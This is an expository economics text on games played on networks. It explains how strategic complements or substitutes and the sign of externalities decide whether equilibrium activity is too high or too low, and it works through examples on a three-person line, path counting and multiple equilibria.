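# When behaviour in networks is too high or too low: complements, substitutes and externalities

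## Two properties of games on networks

A game on a network is an economic model in which each person chooses how much of some activity to do, such as studying, stealing, getting vaccinated or fishing, and each choice affects the people she is linked to. Because each person weighs her own costs and benefits while some of the consequences fall on others, people can end up doing more or less than would be best for the group. Economists use these models to find out whether people do too much or too little, by how much, and whether a tax, a subsidy or some other policy would reduce the gap. In their survey *Networks*, Jackson, Rogers and Zenou (2016) note that, with a few exceptions, economists ignored social networks until the 1990s.

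### The parts of the game

The model consists of a set of people and a network G, a table of who affects whom. Its entry G_ij is 1 if persons i and j have a link and 0 if they don't. People with a link are neighbours. Each person i chooses an action a_i, a number for how much of an activity she does, such as hours of study or days at sea. For a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to get a vaccine, the action is 1 or 0. Her payoff u_i measures how well off she is after costs, and it depends on her own action and those of her neighbours. People further away affect her payoff only indirectly, by influencing what her neighbours do.

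A person's best reply is the action that gives her the highest payoff, taking everyone else's actions as given. If everyone's action is a best reply to the others' actions, nobody gains by changing only her own, and the actions form a Nash equilibrium. Like most of the field, *Games on Networks* (Jackson and Zenou, 2012) uses equilibrium to predict what people will do.

An equilibrium can be a bad outcome, and the usual way to judge it is by welfare, the sum of the payoffs of everyone who is counted. The social optimum is the set of actions that maximises welfare. A person's action is too high if it is above its level at the social optimum and too low if it is below. The same comparison can be made for the total of everyone's actions, possibly with a different answer. Both answers can depend on who is counted. If welfare includes the payoffs of a gang's members but not those of the people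 they rob, more robbery may increase measured welfare.

### Three people in a line

The smallest connected network in which people hold different positions is three people in a line. Person 2 is in the centre and is linked to persons 1 and 3, who are at the ends and are not linked to each other.

| G | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
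| Person 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For the payoff, much of the literature uses one formula:

u_i = a_i − ½a_i² + φ × a_i × (sum of the neighbours' actions)

The first term is what a person gets out of the activity by herself. The second is her cost, which climbs faster and faster, so that each extra hour is harder than the last. The third term ties her to her neighbours, and the number φ, the interaction strength, sets how tightly. Jackson and Zenou keep φ above zero; *Welfare and Distributional Effects of Joint Intervention in Networks* (2022) has the same formula with φ of either sign. In the line, the three payoffs are:

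- Person 1: a_1 − ½a_1² + φ a_1 a_2
- Person 2: a_2 − ½a_2² + φ a_2 (a_1 + a_3)
- Person 3: a_3 − ½a_3² + φ a_3 a_2

This formula gives simple best replies. Person i's marginal payoff from her own action is 1 − a_i + φ × (sum of the neighbours' actions), and she raises her action until this reaches zero. Her best reply is therefore 1 + φ × (sum of the neighbours' actions), or zero if that number is negative. Without neighbours she would choose 1. Suppose φ is 0.2 and the people at the ends each choose 1. The best reply of the person in the centre is then 1.4, and it rises to 1.8 if the people at the ends each choose 2. If φ is −0.2 instead, her best replies in the same two cases are 0.6 and 0.2.

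Jackson and Zenou show that, when φ is positive, the game has a single equilibrium if φ times the largest eigenvalue of G is below 1. This eigenvalue measures how strongly the network can amplify a change. For the line it is the square root of 2, so φ must be below about 0.71. Above that, each round of replies is bigger than the one before and the actions grow without end. The social optimum needs a stricter limit, about 0.35, because welfare includes the effect of each link on both of the people it joins.

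### Effects on payoffs and effects on incentives

Now let person j raise her action slightly while everyone else stays put, and look at her neighbour i.

One property is the externality, the effect of j's action on i's payoff, measured by the derivative ∂u_i/∂a_j. The externality is positive if i is better off when j's action increases, and negative if i is worse off. Smoking, for example, has a negative externality because a smoker's neighbour breathes the smoke whether or not she smokes herself.

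The other property is whether i has more reason to act when j does more. Her gain from a bit more of her own action is ∂u_i/∂a_i, and the cross-derivative ∂²u_i/∂a_i∂a_j measures how that gain changes with a_j. If the cross-derivative is positive, a higher action by j raises i's gain from raising hers, and the actions are strategic complements. If it is negative, they are strategic substitutes. For yes-or-no actions, the equivalent measure is i's gain from acting when j acts minus her gain from acting when j doesn't. A positive difference means the actions are complements, and a negative one means they are substitutes.

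Cooper and John (1988) drew this distinction with the same two derivatives in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, a paper about unemployment. They described externalities, which they called spillovers, as interactions at the level of payoffs, and complementarities as interactions at the level of strategies. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer introduced the terms "complements" and "substitutes" in this sense in a 1985 article on competing firms.

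Complements and substitutes are easy to confuse with positive and negative externalities, partly because the standard payoff links them. In that payoff, the externality between neighbours is φ × a_i and the cross-derivative is φ, so the two have the same sign as long as people do some of the activity. As Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2017) explain in *Targeting Interventions in Networks*, a positive φ gives complements and positive externalities, while a negative φ gives substitutes and negative externalities, as among firms that invest and then compete in a market. The formula therefore excludes complements with negative externalities and substitutes with positive externalities.

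Their remedy is to add a "pure externality", a term that depends only on other people's actions. Person i can't change it, so it drops out of her best reply. Suppose each person in the line also loses k for every unit her neighbours do. Best replies are still 1 + φ × (sum of the neighbours' actions), so the equilibrium stays the same, but welfare changes. With φ at 0.2 and her own action at 1.4, person 2 used to gain 0.28 from one more unit by a neighbour. If k is 1, she loses 0.72 instead, so the externality is now negative even though the game still has complements.

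The two properties can also vary separately when both come from a single term in the payoff. In *Network Games*, Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues (2006) consider people whose benefit is f(own action + λ × sum of neighbours' actions), where f is a rising function. The externality has the same sign as λ, but whether the actions are complements or substitutes also depends on the curvature of f. If λ = 1, neighbours' actions help. The actions are then substitutes if f flattens out, as when friends pass on information and the tenth fact is worth less than the first, because a neighbour's effort makes one's own less worthwhile. If f gets steeper, they are complements. If λ is negative, people care about being ahead of their neighbours. A flattening f then gives complements with a negative externality, because a neighbour's effort leaves one further behind, which lowers one's benefit and makes one's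 own effort more worthwhile.

All of this assumes that "more" means the same thing for everyone. Suppose a health department counted people who stay unvaccinated instead of people who get the vaccine. The externality would switch from positive to negative, and "too few" would become "too many". The actions would still be substitutes, because staying unvaccinated is riskier when more of one's neighbours do the same. Neary (2026) proves in *When are complements and substitutes dual?* that reversing the actions at both ends of a link preserves complements and substitutes, while reversing the action at only one end turns complements into substitutes and vice versa. It is possible to switch every link in a network this way exactly when its people can be divided into two groups with links only between the groups. This is possible in the line, where the centre is one group and the ends are the other,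 but not in a triangle. In the line, one could therefore turn complements into substitutes by measuring only the centre's action backwards, though her "too high" would then become "too low".

### One activity for each combination

Two yes-or-no properties make four kinds of game. The usual examples are these.

| | Positive externality | Negative externality |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategic complements** | Studying with friends | Crime |
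| **Strategic substitutes** | Vaccination | Fishing a shared stock |

A student whose friends work hard learns more from an hour of work, and she also benefits from what they know. In the models of crime, a person's returns to crime likewise rise with her friends' criminal activity, but crime has negative externalities once its victims are counted. A vaccinated neighbour is less likely to infect anyone, which benefits those around her and gives them less reason to get the vaccine themselves. A boat that takes more fish leaves fewer for the other crews, so they are worse off and gain less from another day at sea.

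These are conventions about typical cases, and the choice of row in particular is an empirical question. The right row for vaccination, for example, is uncertain. Before the rollout of the Covid-19 vaccines, Agranov, Elliott and Ortoleva (2021), in *The importance of Social Norms against Strategic Effects*, surveyed about 1,500 Americans on whether they planned to take one and how many others they thought would. People who expected higher uptake were keener to be vaccinated, the opposite of what we would expect if free riding on other people's protection were the main force. A 10% rise in expected uptake went with a 6.8% rise in a person's own propensity to vaccinate. The curve flattened once people expected more than 80% to take the vaccine, which is roughly where free riding should start to have an effect. These are stated plans, and the link is a correlation, which may arise because people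 who trust a vaccine assume that others trust it too.

An experiment avoids that last problem. Galizzi, Lau and colleagues (2022), in *Bandwagoning, free‐riding and heterogeneity in influenza vaccine decisions*, randomly assigned 1,365 British adults to seven groups with different messages about flu vaccine coverage. The messages raised people's intentions to get the vaccine, and the effect grew with the stated coverage up to 75%. Above that, it stayed flat or declined. The experiment measured intentions rather than vaccinations, but the pattern suggests that one activity can have complements over part of its range and something closer to substitutes near the top. The externality stays positive throughout, since a vaccinated neighbour protects others either way.

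Protests can be games of substitutes, though models often treat them as games of complements, assuming that people are more likely to join when they expect a larger crowd. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Are Protests Games of Strategic Complements or Substitutes?*, asked university students in Hong Kong whether they planned to join an upcoming pro-democracy march and what turnout they expected. The day before the march, they told a random subset of the students what others were actually planning. Students who learned that more people would go than they had expected became less likely to go themselves, and those who learned that fewer would go became more likely. The study covers only one movement in one city, but it provides direct evidence on incentives that models had usually assumed.

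### What decides between too much and too little

Jackson, Rogers and Zenou write that whether behaviour in a network is above or below the social optimum depends on whether actions are complements or substitutes, because that determines whether other people's behaviour amplifies or mutes one's own, and on whether the externalities are positive or negative. This claim sounds natural but is hard to make precise. They illustrate it with education and crime, which are both complements and have similar feedback. Yet students study too little, so a government could raise welfare by subsidising study or making it easier, whereas crime harms others and calls for the opposite.

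The illustration does not fully support the claim. It holds complementarity fixed and changes the externality, and the policy reverses, but the same would happen if the externality alone determined whether behaviour is too high or too low. Earlier, the same survey does derive the direction from the externality, stating that people do too little of what has positive externalities and too much of what has negative ones, with no condition about complements or substitutes. This is because people stop too soon when they ignore benefits to others and go on too long when they ignore harms. Jackson and Zenou argued similarly in 2012, calling it obvious that equilibrium effort under the standard payoff is inefficient, given the positive externalities.

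If the sign of the externality is enough to tell whether behaviour is too high or too low, then whether actions are complements or substitutes must matter for something else, perhaps for how far behaviour is from the efficient level. Otherwise, there are networks in which judging by the sign alone gives the wrong answer for some people or even for the total.

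## How the sign of the externality sets the direction of the error

For small changes, the sign of the externality is enough to tell whether people do too much or too little. This follows from the definition of equilibrium and holds for both complements and substitutes. Welfare in this section is the sum of the payoffs of the people in the network.

### A small change from equilibrium

Suppose everyone is at an equilibrium, and person i raises her action slightly while the others stay put. Per unit of her action, welfare W changes by:

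dW/da_i = ∂u_i/∂a_i + (sum of ∂u_j/∂a_i over everyone else)

The first term, the effect on her own payoff, is zero at an equilibrium, because she would do more if it were positive and less if it were negative. This leaves only the second term, her externality on everyone else. A small rise therefore increases welfare if the externality is positive and reduces it if the externality is negative.

A person who moves away from her equilibrium action loses something, but as the change gets smaller, her loss shrinks much faster than the effect on others. In the line with φ at 0.2, the equilibrium actions are about 1.30 at the ends and 1.52 in the centre. If the person in the centre does 0.1 more, she loses 0.005 and her two neighbours together gain 0.052. If she does 0.01 more, her neighbours gain a tenth as much, but she loses only a hundredth as much. If we add back the pure externality of the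 previous section, with each person losing k = 1 for every unit her neighbours do, the person in the centre still chooses 1.52 and still loses 0.005 by doing 0.1 more. But her neighbours now lose 0.148 between them, so welfare would be higher if she did a little less.

The direction of the error depends only on whether a neighbour's action makes a person better off, not on whether it makes her keener to act, so this argument doesn't use the cross-derivative.

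If externalities are positive and everyone raises her action slightly from equilibrium at once, each person loses almost nothing from her own rise and gains from her neighbours' rises. Everyone who has a neighbour is therefore better off, and there is no need to add up gains and losses. Bowles and Chen (2025), in *Allocation, Distribution, and Policy*, a book of worked problems in microeconomics, apply this to two governments that each set a tax rate to raise as much revenue as possible. When one raises its rate, some jobs move to the other country. The other government then collects more revenue (a positive externality) and has more reason to raise its own rate (complements). In equilibrium both set a rate of 1/(m + 2r), where m measures how readily jobs move between the countries and r measures how many jobs a tax destroys rather than moves. The common rate that would raise the most revenue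 is 1/(2r), which is higher whenever jobs can move at all. The equilibrium rate is "too low" only for the two governments' revenue, and employers might well prefer it to the higher rate.

A different argument covers large changes. Suppose that externalities are positive everywhere, and compare an equilibrium with any outcome in which nobody does more than in equilibrium and some people do less. Raising everyone except person i to the equilibrium level cannot hurt her, because externalities are positive. Then raising her own action to the equilibrium level cannot hurt her either, because that is her best reply. Since i could be anyone, everyone is at least as well off in equilibrium. Berman and Heller (2020) use the same two steps in a proof in *Naive Analytics Equilibrium*, a paper about firms that misjudge their customers. It follows that if the equilibrium isn't optimal, at least one person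 must do more at the social optimum than in equilibrium. With negative externalities, at least one person must do less. This too is true for both complements and substitutes, but it doesn't guarantee that everyone errs in the expected direction, or even that the total is off in that direction.

### When everyone is identical

That gap closes if everyone is alike and takes the same action, the case Cooper and John analysed in 1988. They compared equilibria in which everyone chooses the same action with the common action that would be best for a typical person. Their second proposition is that an equilibrium with externalities, or spillovers, is inefficient. Their third is that with positive spillovers, there is a higher common action at which the typical person's payoff peaks.

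The proof of the third claim adds one step to the small-change argument. At the equilibrium, the typical person's payoff rises when everyone does slightly more. Cooper and John assume that it falls as everyone nears the maximum possible action, so it must peak somewhere in between. They note that with negative spillovers, people would all instead prefer some common action below the equilibrium.

Neither proposition requires strategic complementarity, which is easy to miss because the paper is mostly about complements. Its explanations of how an economy can have several equilibria, and of why a shock to one person can set off a larger total response, do require it. The basic result on too much and too little depends on symmetry. Where people hold different positions, as in the line, the best outcome usually has them doing different amounts, and comparing common actions can't show who should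 do more.

### The four combinations

Two linked people are enough to see both properties at work. Take person 3 out of the line and give each of the remaining two this payoff:

u_i = a_i − ½a_i² + φ a_i a_j + ψ a_j

The last term is the pure externality again, with ψ in place of −k so that it can have either sign. The best reply is still 1 + φa_j, so in equilibrium both choose 1/(1 − φ). If both choose the same action a, each gets (1 + ψ)a − (½ − φ)a², which is highest at a = (1 + ψ)/(1 − 2φ). If φ is between −½ and ½, no unequal pair of actions gives higher welfare, so this is the social optimum. The table shows the results for φ = ±0.25 and ψ = ±0.5.

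| | Externality at equilibrium | Equilibrium action | Optimal action | Payoff at equilibrium | Payoff at optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Complements, positive externality** | 0.83 | 1.33 | 3 | 1.56 | 2.25 |
| **Complements, negative externality** | −0.17 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| **Substitutes, positive externality** | 0.30 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| **Substitutes, negative externality** | −0.70 | 0.8 | 0.33 | −0.08 | 0.08 |

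With either complements or substitutes, behaviour is too low when the externality is positive and too high when it is negative. Changing the sign of ψ moves the optimum to the other side of the equilibrium but does not change the equilibrium. With substitutes and a negative externality, the two people are worse off in equilibrium than if neither did anything, since both would then get zero. Neither can avoid this alone, because if one of them stopped, she would still bear the harm from the other's action and would lose the benefit of her own.

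Bowles and Chen prove the general result for a payoff of this form: the equilibrium is above the optimum if and only if the externality is negative, whether actions are complements or substitutes. In the example there is an exact formula for the gap:

optimum − equilibrium = (externality at equilibrium) / (1 − 2φ)

The denominator is positive for any φ below ½, so it can change the size of the gap but not its direction. The gap is twice the externality when φ is 0.25 and two thirds of the externality when φ is −0.25.

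When ψ is zero, the payoff is the standard one. With φ at 0.25, people choose 1.33 when 2 would be best, and with φ at −0.25 they choose 0.8 when 0.67 would be best. Activity is too low with complements and too high with substitutes for every value of φ that the formula allows. The sign of the externality determines the direction of the error, but without ψ that sign always matches the sign of φ, so someone who knew only this formula might attribute the direction to complements and substitutes instead.

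A pure externality reverses the direction of the error only if it outweighs the effect that comes with φ. When φ is 0.25, the direction changes at ψ = −⅓, where the equilibrium is optimal. If ψ is −0.2, a neighbour's action does some separate harm, but people still do too little. Galeotti and colleagues need a similar condition in their example of teenage smoking, in which friends' smoking makes a teenager keener to smoke and also harms her. They subtract a multiple of everyone else's smoking from the standard payoff and require the multiple to be "sufficiently large". If it were small, teenagers in the model would smoke too little. Applied work therefore has to consider an activity's whole effect on other people's payoffs, including any company or help they get from it, rather than only the harm.

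Whether actions are complements or substitutes also affects what a person would do if she could commit to an action before the other chose. Bowles and Chen show that this first mover always does better than in the ordinary equilibrium, while the second mover gains if actions are complements and loses if they are substitutes. With a positive externality of ψ = 0.5 and complements, the first mover raises her action from 1.33 to 1.57, because the other person will follow her to 1.39. With substitutes, she lowers it from 0.8 to 0.71, because the other person will then go up from 0.8 to 0.82. Both people were already doing too little, and she moves further from the optimum because she benefits from leaving more of the work to the other person. The sign of the externality therefore determines the direction in which the group should move, but the direction in which a strategic individual moves also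 depends on whether actions are complements or substitutes.

### Measuring the action backwards

"Too little study" and "too much leisure" describe the same finding, just as "too few vaccinated" and "too many unvaccinated" do. Suppose the two people with complements and a positive externality are students who each have four hours a day to divide between study and leisure. In equilibrium each studies for 1.33 hours when 3 would be best, and so has 2.67 hours of leisure when 1 would be best.

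Berman and Heller prove that measuring everybody's action in the opposite direction changes the sign of the externality but not that of the cross-derivative. One of their examples is price competition. Two firms have no costs, and each sells 20 units minus its own price plus 0.8 times its rival's price. In equilibrium both charge about 17 and earn about 278, whereas they would each earn 500 if both charged 50. A higher price helps the rival, so for the firms prices are too low. Equivalently, a discount harms the rival, and their discounts from a list price of 50 are too deep. Both descriptions consider only the firms' profits and leave out the customers, who benefit from lower prices.

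Reversing everyone's action changes the sign of the externality but does not turn complements into substitutes. Theft, for example, is an activity with complements and a negative externality, while leaving other people's property alone is one with complements and a positive externality. Studying and stealing are therefore more alike than they look. The contrast between them is real, but it depends on whether the activity we happen to measure helps or harms other people.

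Reversing the order of only some people's actions can turn substitutes into complements. In *Strategic complementarity in games*, a survey of the mathematics of complements, Vives and Vravosinos (2024) give the standard case of two firms choosing how much to produce. The firms' outputs are substitutes, but if one measures the second firm's output backwards, the game has complements. They treat the ordering of actions as a modelling choice, and add that someone who already knew the equilibria could order the actions so that most games have complements, though this isn't much use in practice.

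Partial reversal, however, gives the externalities different signs. Suppose the actions are substitutes with a negative externality, and both people choose 0.8 when the optimum is 0.33. If person 2's action is measured by how far she stays below a limit of 2, she holds back 1.2 in equilibrium and should hold back 1.67. The actions are now complements, since each person does more when the other does. But person 1's action harms person 2, while person 2's restraint helps person 1. Person 1 does too much and person 2 holds back too little, as the rule predicts when applied to each person separately. The game no longer fits in any of the four boxes, because its externalities don't share a single sign.

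In larger networks, a partial reversal can switch every link only under the two-group condition that Neary proved. A triangle fails this condition. If we reverse person 1 but not person 2, we must reverse person 3 to switch her link to person 2, but we must leave her unreversed to switch her link to person 1. The same problem arises in any ring with an odd number of people, and a network without such a ring always meets the condition. Neary works with yes-or-no actions, but the method extends to any actions that can be ordered from less to more.

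Relabelling neither creates nor destroys equilibria, so facts about equilibria carry over from complements to substitutes. Yes-or-no games with complements always have an equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random. Neary shows that games with substitutes are guaranteed one on exactly those networks where the relabelling is possible. On a ring of five people who each want to do the opposite of the person before them, no such equilibrium exists. Results about welfare don't carry over so easily. Vives and Vravosinos report that with complements and positive externalities, everyone prefers the equilibrium with the highest actions. This no longer follows after relabelling only one group's actions, because "highest" then means that one group does a lot and the other does little, which may suit only one of them.

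### How far the rule reaches

The small-change argument works only if people can make small changes. Suppose the time and discomfort of vaccination amount to a loss of 3 for someone, and the protection is worth 1 to her and 1 to her neighbour. She stays unvaccinated, and vaccinating her would lower welfare by 1 even though the externality is positive. When the choice is yes or no, switching raises welfare only if the externality exceeds what the person would lose by switching. The same applies to people who do none of an activity when they could do a little, because they may be far from wanting to start.

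Sometimes the externality has no single sign. Galeotti and colleagues describe managers who invest in their own divisions and also want to keep their investment close to that of other divisions. A colleague's extra investment helps a manager as long as he invests less than she does, but can hurt her once he invests far more. One then has to add up the effects of each manager's investment on the others at the equilibrium in question, and may find that one manager invests too much and another too little.

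Even when all externalities have the same sign, the rule gives only the direction in which a small change from the equilibrium would raise welfare. The social optimum may be far from the equilibrium, and moving to it changes everyone else's actions too. With complements, each person's increase makes her neighbours' increases more worthwhile. With substitutes, it makes them less worthwhile, so a person may do more at the equilibrium than at the optimum, even though a small increase in her action from the equilibrium would raise welfare.

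## Complements: everyone errs in the same direction, and feedback widens the gap

When actions are complements, the sign of the externality determines whether people do too little or too much, however far the equilibrium is from the social optimum, which again maximises the sum of payoffs across the network. If externalities are positive, nobody does more in equilibrium than at the optimum, and if they are negative, nobody does less. Feedback between people can make the gap very large, and it can also create several equilibria, some much worse than others.

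### Solving the standard payoff

In equilibrium, each person's action is 1 + φ × (sum of her neighbours' actions). If a is the list of everyone's actions, **1** a list of ones and I the identity matrix, these equations become a = **1** + φGa, and the solution is:

a* = (I − φG)⁻¹**1**

At the optimum, each person also takes into account what another unit of her action is worth to her neighbours. Since links run both ways, this is φ × (sum of her neighbours' actions), exactly what the neighbours add to her own gain. Her action should therefore be 1 + 2φ × (sum of her neighbours' actions), which gives:

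aᴼ = (I − 2φG)⁻¹**1**

The optimum is the same as the equilibrium of a game with twice the interaction strength.

In the line with φ at 0.25, the equilibrium equations are centre = 1 + 0.5 × end and end = 1 + 0.25 × centre, so the centre does 1.71 and each end does 1.43. To find the optimum, we double φ. The equations become centre = 1 + end and end = 1 + 0.5 × centre, so at the optimum the centre does 4 and each end does 3.

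A person who plays her best reply gets a payoff of half the square of her action, so equilibrium welfare is 3.51. At the optimum, welfare is half the sum of the actions, which is 5. The centre gets 4 − 8 + 6 = 2 and each end gets 3 − 4.5 + 3 = 1.5. Jackson and Zenou also use half the sum of squares for the optimum, which would give 17 here, but that formula holds only when everyone plays her best reply.

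All three people are better off at the optimum than in equilibrium, where the centre's payoff is 1.47 and each end's is 1.02. But none of them would stay at the optimum, because if the others did, the centre would do 2.5 instead of 4, and each end would do 2 instead of 3. Keeping them there takes a subsidy or some other change in incentives.

| φ | Equilibrium (centre, ends) | Optimum (centre, ends) | Welfare at equilibrium | Welfare at optimum |
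|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.22, 1.12 | 1.52, 1.30 | 2.01 | 2.07 |
| 0.2 | 1.52, 1.30 | 2.65, 2.06 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| 0.25 | 1.71, 1.43 | 4, 3 | 3.51 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 1.95, 1.59 | 7.86, 5.71 | 4.42 | 9.64 |
| 0.35 | 2.25, 1.79 | 120, 85 | 5.73 | 145 |

When φ is small, people do too little but lose almost nothing by it. As φ approaches 0.35, the equilibrium barely moves while the optimum rises steeply. The last row shows how sensitive the optimum is to φ, though nobody could actually study 85 times as much as she would alone. Someone who estimated φ at 0.3 when it was 0.25 would get the equilibrium roughly right but put the optimum at almost twice its true level.

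### Counting paths

The inverse matrix in the equilibrium formula is the sum of an endless series:

(I − φG)⁻¹ = I + φG + φ²G² + φ³G³ + …

The entry of Gᵏ in row i and column j is the number of k-step paths from person i to person j, including paths that go back over the same link. Person i's equilibrium action is therefore the number of paths that start at her, with each k-step path weighted by φᵏ. This weighted count is her Katz-Bonacich centrality, which the sociologist Phillip Bonacich proposed in 1987, building on Leo Katz's 1953 measure of status. *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted* (Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou, 2006) connected it to equilibrium behaviour. The paper also allows for everyone competing with everyone else, which makes actions proportional to centrality rather than equal to it.

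In the line, the centre has one path of no steps, two of one step, two of two steps (to either end and back) and four of three steps. Each end has one, one, two and two. With φ at 0.25, the sums are:

- Centre: 1 + 0.5 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + … = 1.71
- Each end: 1 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.031 + … = 1.43

Golub (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, describes the terms of the series as ripples. Suppose everyone starts at 1, the action she would choose alone, and in each later round chooses her best response to the others' previous actions. The centre's action rises to 1.5, then 1.625, then 1.69, as each round adds another term.

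The optimum counts the same paths as the equilibrium but gives one-step paths twice the weight, two-step paths four times and three-step paths eight times. Every term is at least as large as in equilibrium, which proves that nobody does too much under the standard payoff. The extra weight on long paths favours people in central positions. In equilibrium the person in the centre does a fifth more than each person at an end, and at the optimum a third more.

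Ballester and colleagues prove that the sum is finite exactly when φ times the largest eigenvalue of G is below 1, the limit given earlier for the equilibrium. That eigenvalue lies between the average number of neighbours and the largest number anyone has. If everyone has ten neighbours, the eigenvalue is 10, so φ must be below 0.1 for the equilibrium to exist and below 0.05 for the optimum.

Adding a single link can eliminate the optimum. If persons 1 and 3 also become neighbours, the line turns into a triangle, and with φ at 0.25 everyone does 2 in equilibrium. But if all three do the same amount a, each gets a − ½a² + ½a² = a, so they could always do better by all doing more. In practice a limit on time or energy would stop them, but the formula doesn't specify that limit.

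The welfare loss also depends on who has the most to gain from the activity on her own. Golub shows that the worst possible ratio of optimal to equilibrium welfare is (1 − ρ)²/(1 − 2ρ), where ρ is φ times the largest eigenvalue. For the line with φ at 0.25, the actual ratio of 1.424 is close to the worst case of 1.427. The formula requires that links work equally in both directions and that everyone's costs rise equally fast, and Golub warns that neither is likely to hold in most applications. A study of Belgian manufacturers, cited by Vives and Vravosinos, found such differences among firms that set prices, with strong complementarities for large firms and none for small ones.

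Suppose links run one way, so that the two people at the ends are influenced by the centre but don't influence her. With φ at 0.25, the centre does 1 in equilibrium and each end does 1.25. At the optimum, the centre does 1.71 and each end does 1.43. All three do too little in equilibrium, but the centre, who does the least, should do the most. This is because a person's equilibrium action depends on who influences her, while the benefit she ignores depends on whom she influences.

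### The social multiplier

Suppose a prize raises everyone's gain from each unit of activity by 0.1. Without feedback, each person in the line would do 0.1 more, or 0.3 in total. With feedback, at φ = 0.25, the total rises by 0.46. The ratio of the second increase to the first, 1.52, is the social multiplier. For two linked people it is 1/(1 − φ), or 1.33.

If only one person is offered the prize, the multiplier depends on her position. It is 1.71 for the centre and 1.43 for an end, the same numbers as their equilibrium actions. The numbers match because, as Golub shows, when links run both ways, Katz-Bonacich centrality measures both how much a person does and how much the total rises when she alone becomes keener.

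Cooper and John prove that, in their symmetric game, the multiplier is above 1 if and only if actions are complements. A multiplier above 1 does not by itself make behaviour inefficient. For example, the two people in the previous section with φ = 0.25 and ψ = −⅓ have a multiplier of 1.33, but their equilibrium is optimal because the externality is zero.

When there is an externality, however, feedback enlarges its effect. The two-person formula for the gap extends to any network with the standard payoff:

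aᴼ − a* = (I − 2φG)⁻¹ × (each person's externality at equilibrium)

In the line, another unit by the centre is worth 0.71 to the two ends together, and another unit by an end is worth 0.43 to the centre. If the centre took her effect on the ends into account and they did not change their behaviour, she would do 0.71 more. But if everyone takes their effect on others into account, each increase makes the others' increases more valuable. The full gap is 2.29 for the centre and 1.57 for each end, and feedback accounts for more than two thirds of it.

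### Why nobody errs the other way

Path counting proves the result for the standard payoff, but a more general argument assumes only that actions are complements and that externalities have the same sign throughout.

Suppose externalities are positive, and take any equilibrium and any optimum. If some people do less at the optimum than in equilibrium, we can raise all of them to their equilibrium actions and leave everyone else's action unchanged. Everyone then does at least as much as in equilibrium.

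People who did not change their actions cannot be worse off, since others only did more. Someone who raised her action to its equilibrium level cannot be worse off either, by the same two steps as in the earlier argument for large changes. The others' increases cannot hurt her, and neither can her own. The second step now requires complements, because some of the others may be above their equilibrium actions. With complements, this makes her own increase at least as worthwhile as it would be in equilibrium.

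Nobody is worse off, so welfare is at least as high as at the optimum we started from, and the new outcome must also be an optimum. Therefore, in at least one optimum, everyone's action is at or above her equilibrium action. If there is only one optimum, as in the line, it must be this one.

The argument for negative externalities is the same with the directions reversed. If some people do more at the optimum than in equilibrium, lowering them to their equilibrium actions cannot hurt anyone else. Their neighbours are then all at or below their own equilibrium actions, so with complements the people who were lowered have no reason to do more than in equilibrium. Some optimum therefore has everyone at or below their equilibrium action.

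As an example of the pure externality, suppose each person in the line loses 0.5 for every unit her neighbours do, with φ still at 0.25. The externality is then negative as long as nobody does more than 2. The equilibrium is still 1.71 for the centre and 1.43 for the ends, but the optimum is now 1 for everyone, which raises total welfare from 0.37 to 0.5. Although everyone does too much in equilibrium, only the ends gain from moving to the optimum. Their welfare rises from 0.16 to 0.25 each, while the centre's falls from 0.04 to 0.

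With substitutes, the second step could fail, because neighbours who have exceeded their equilibrium actions could make a person's own move a mistake. The argument doesn't rely on small changes, so it also covers yes-or-no choices. With complements and positive externalities, there is an optimum at which everyone who acts in equilibrium still acts. Since nobody loses at any point, the argument also holds when welfare gives some people more weight than others.

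Milgrom and Roberts (1990) observe in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* that, with complements, positive externalities and smooth payoffs, even the best equilibrium is inefficient and everyone would prefer some outcome in which each person does more, unless people have already reached the upper limit of what they can do. They call this elementary and leave out the proof. The two-step argument adds that an optimum, and not only a better outcome, lies above the equilibrium.

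### Several equilibria

The standard payoff has one equilibrium because its best replies are straight lines. In many activities, best replies are not straight lines. For example, a messaging app is useless to someone whose friends don't have it, quickly becomes useful as they join, and gains little from the last few.

Cooper and John explain when a game between identical people can have several equilibria in which everyone does the same. On a graph of one person's best reply against the common action of all the others, these equilibria are the points where the curve meets the 45-degree line, because there her best reply is to do what the others do. With substitutes the curve slopes down, so it can meet the line only once. With complements it slopes up and may meet the line several times, but only if it is at least as steep as the line somewhere, so that she matches an increase by the others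 at least one for one. Complements are therefore necessary but not sufficient for several such equilibria. Games with substitutes can still have several equilibria in which people do different amounts.

Vives (2007), in *Games of Strategic Complementarities*, uses an S-shaped best reply, and we can put one into the line. Let x be the average action of a person's neighbours, and suppose each unit of her own action brings her 5x²/(4 + x²) and costs her more the more she does:

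u_i = a_i × 5x²/(4 + x²) − ½a_i²

Her best reply is 5x²/(4 + x²), which is close to zero when her neighbours do little, rises steeply and then levels off towards 5. There are exactly three equilibria: everyone does 0, everyone does 1 or everyone does 4. The middle one is unstable. If everyone starts at 0.9, best replies fall to 0.84, then 0.75, and activity dies out. If everyone starts at 1.1, best replies rise to 1.16, then 1.26, and activity climbs to 4.

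The sign of the externality determines which of these equilibria is best. Here it is positive, with payoffs of 0, 0.5 and 8 per person, so everyone prefers the equilibrium with the most activity. Cooper and John show that with negative externalities, everyone prefers the one with the least. Milgrom and Roberts extend the ranking to people who differ. They also consider cases where some people benefit from others' activity and some suffer from it. The highest equilibrium is then best for those who benefit and worst for those who suffer. When a new technology spreads, for instance, people who got little from the old one want as much adoption as possible, while those who were happy with it want as little as possible.

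In this result, complements guarantee that there is a highest and a lowest equilibrium, while the externality determines which of the two people prefer. Complements and externalities also have separate roles in *Network Threshold Games* (2024), which studies people who act once enough of their neighbours do. Stronger links raise activity in both the highest and the lowest equilibrium because actions are complements, but concluding that people are better off also requires positive externalities.

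### Stuck in the worse equilibrium

If everyone in the S-shaped example does 0, nobody gains by moving alone. A person who moved to 4 by herself would get −8. All three would be far better off if they all did 4, and none would then want to change, but each will move only if she expects the others to move too. Cooper and John call this a coordination failure.

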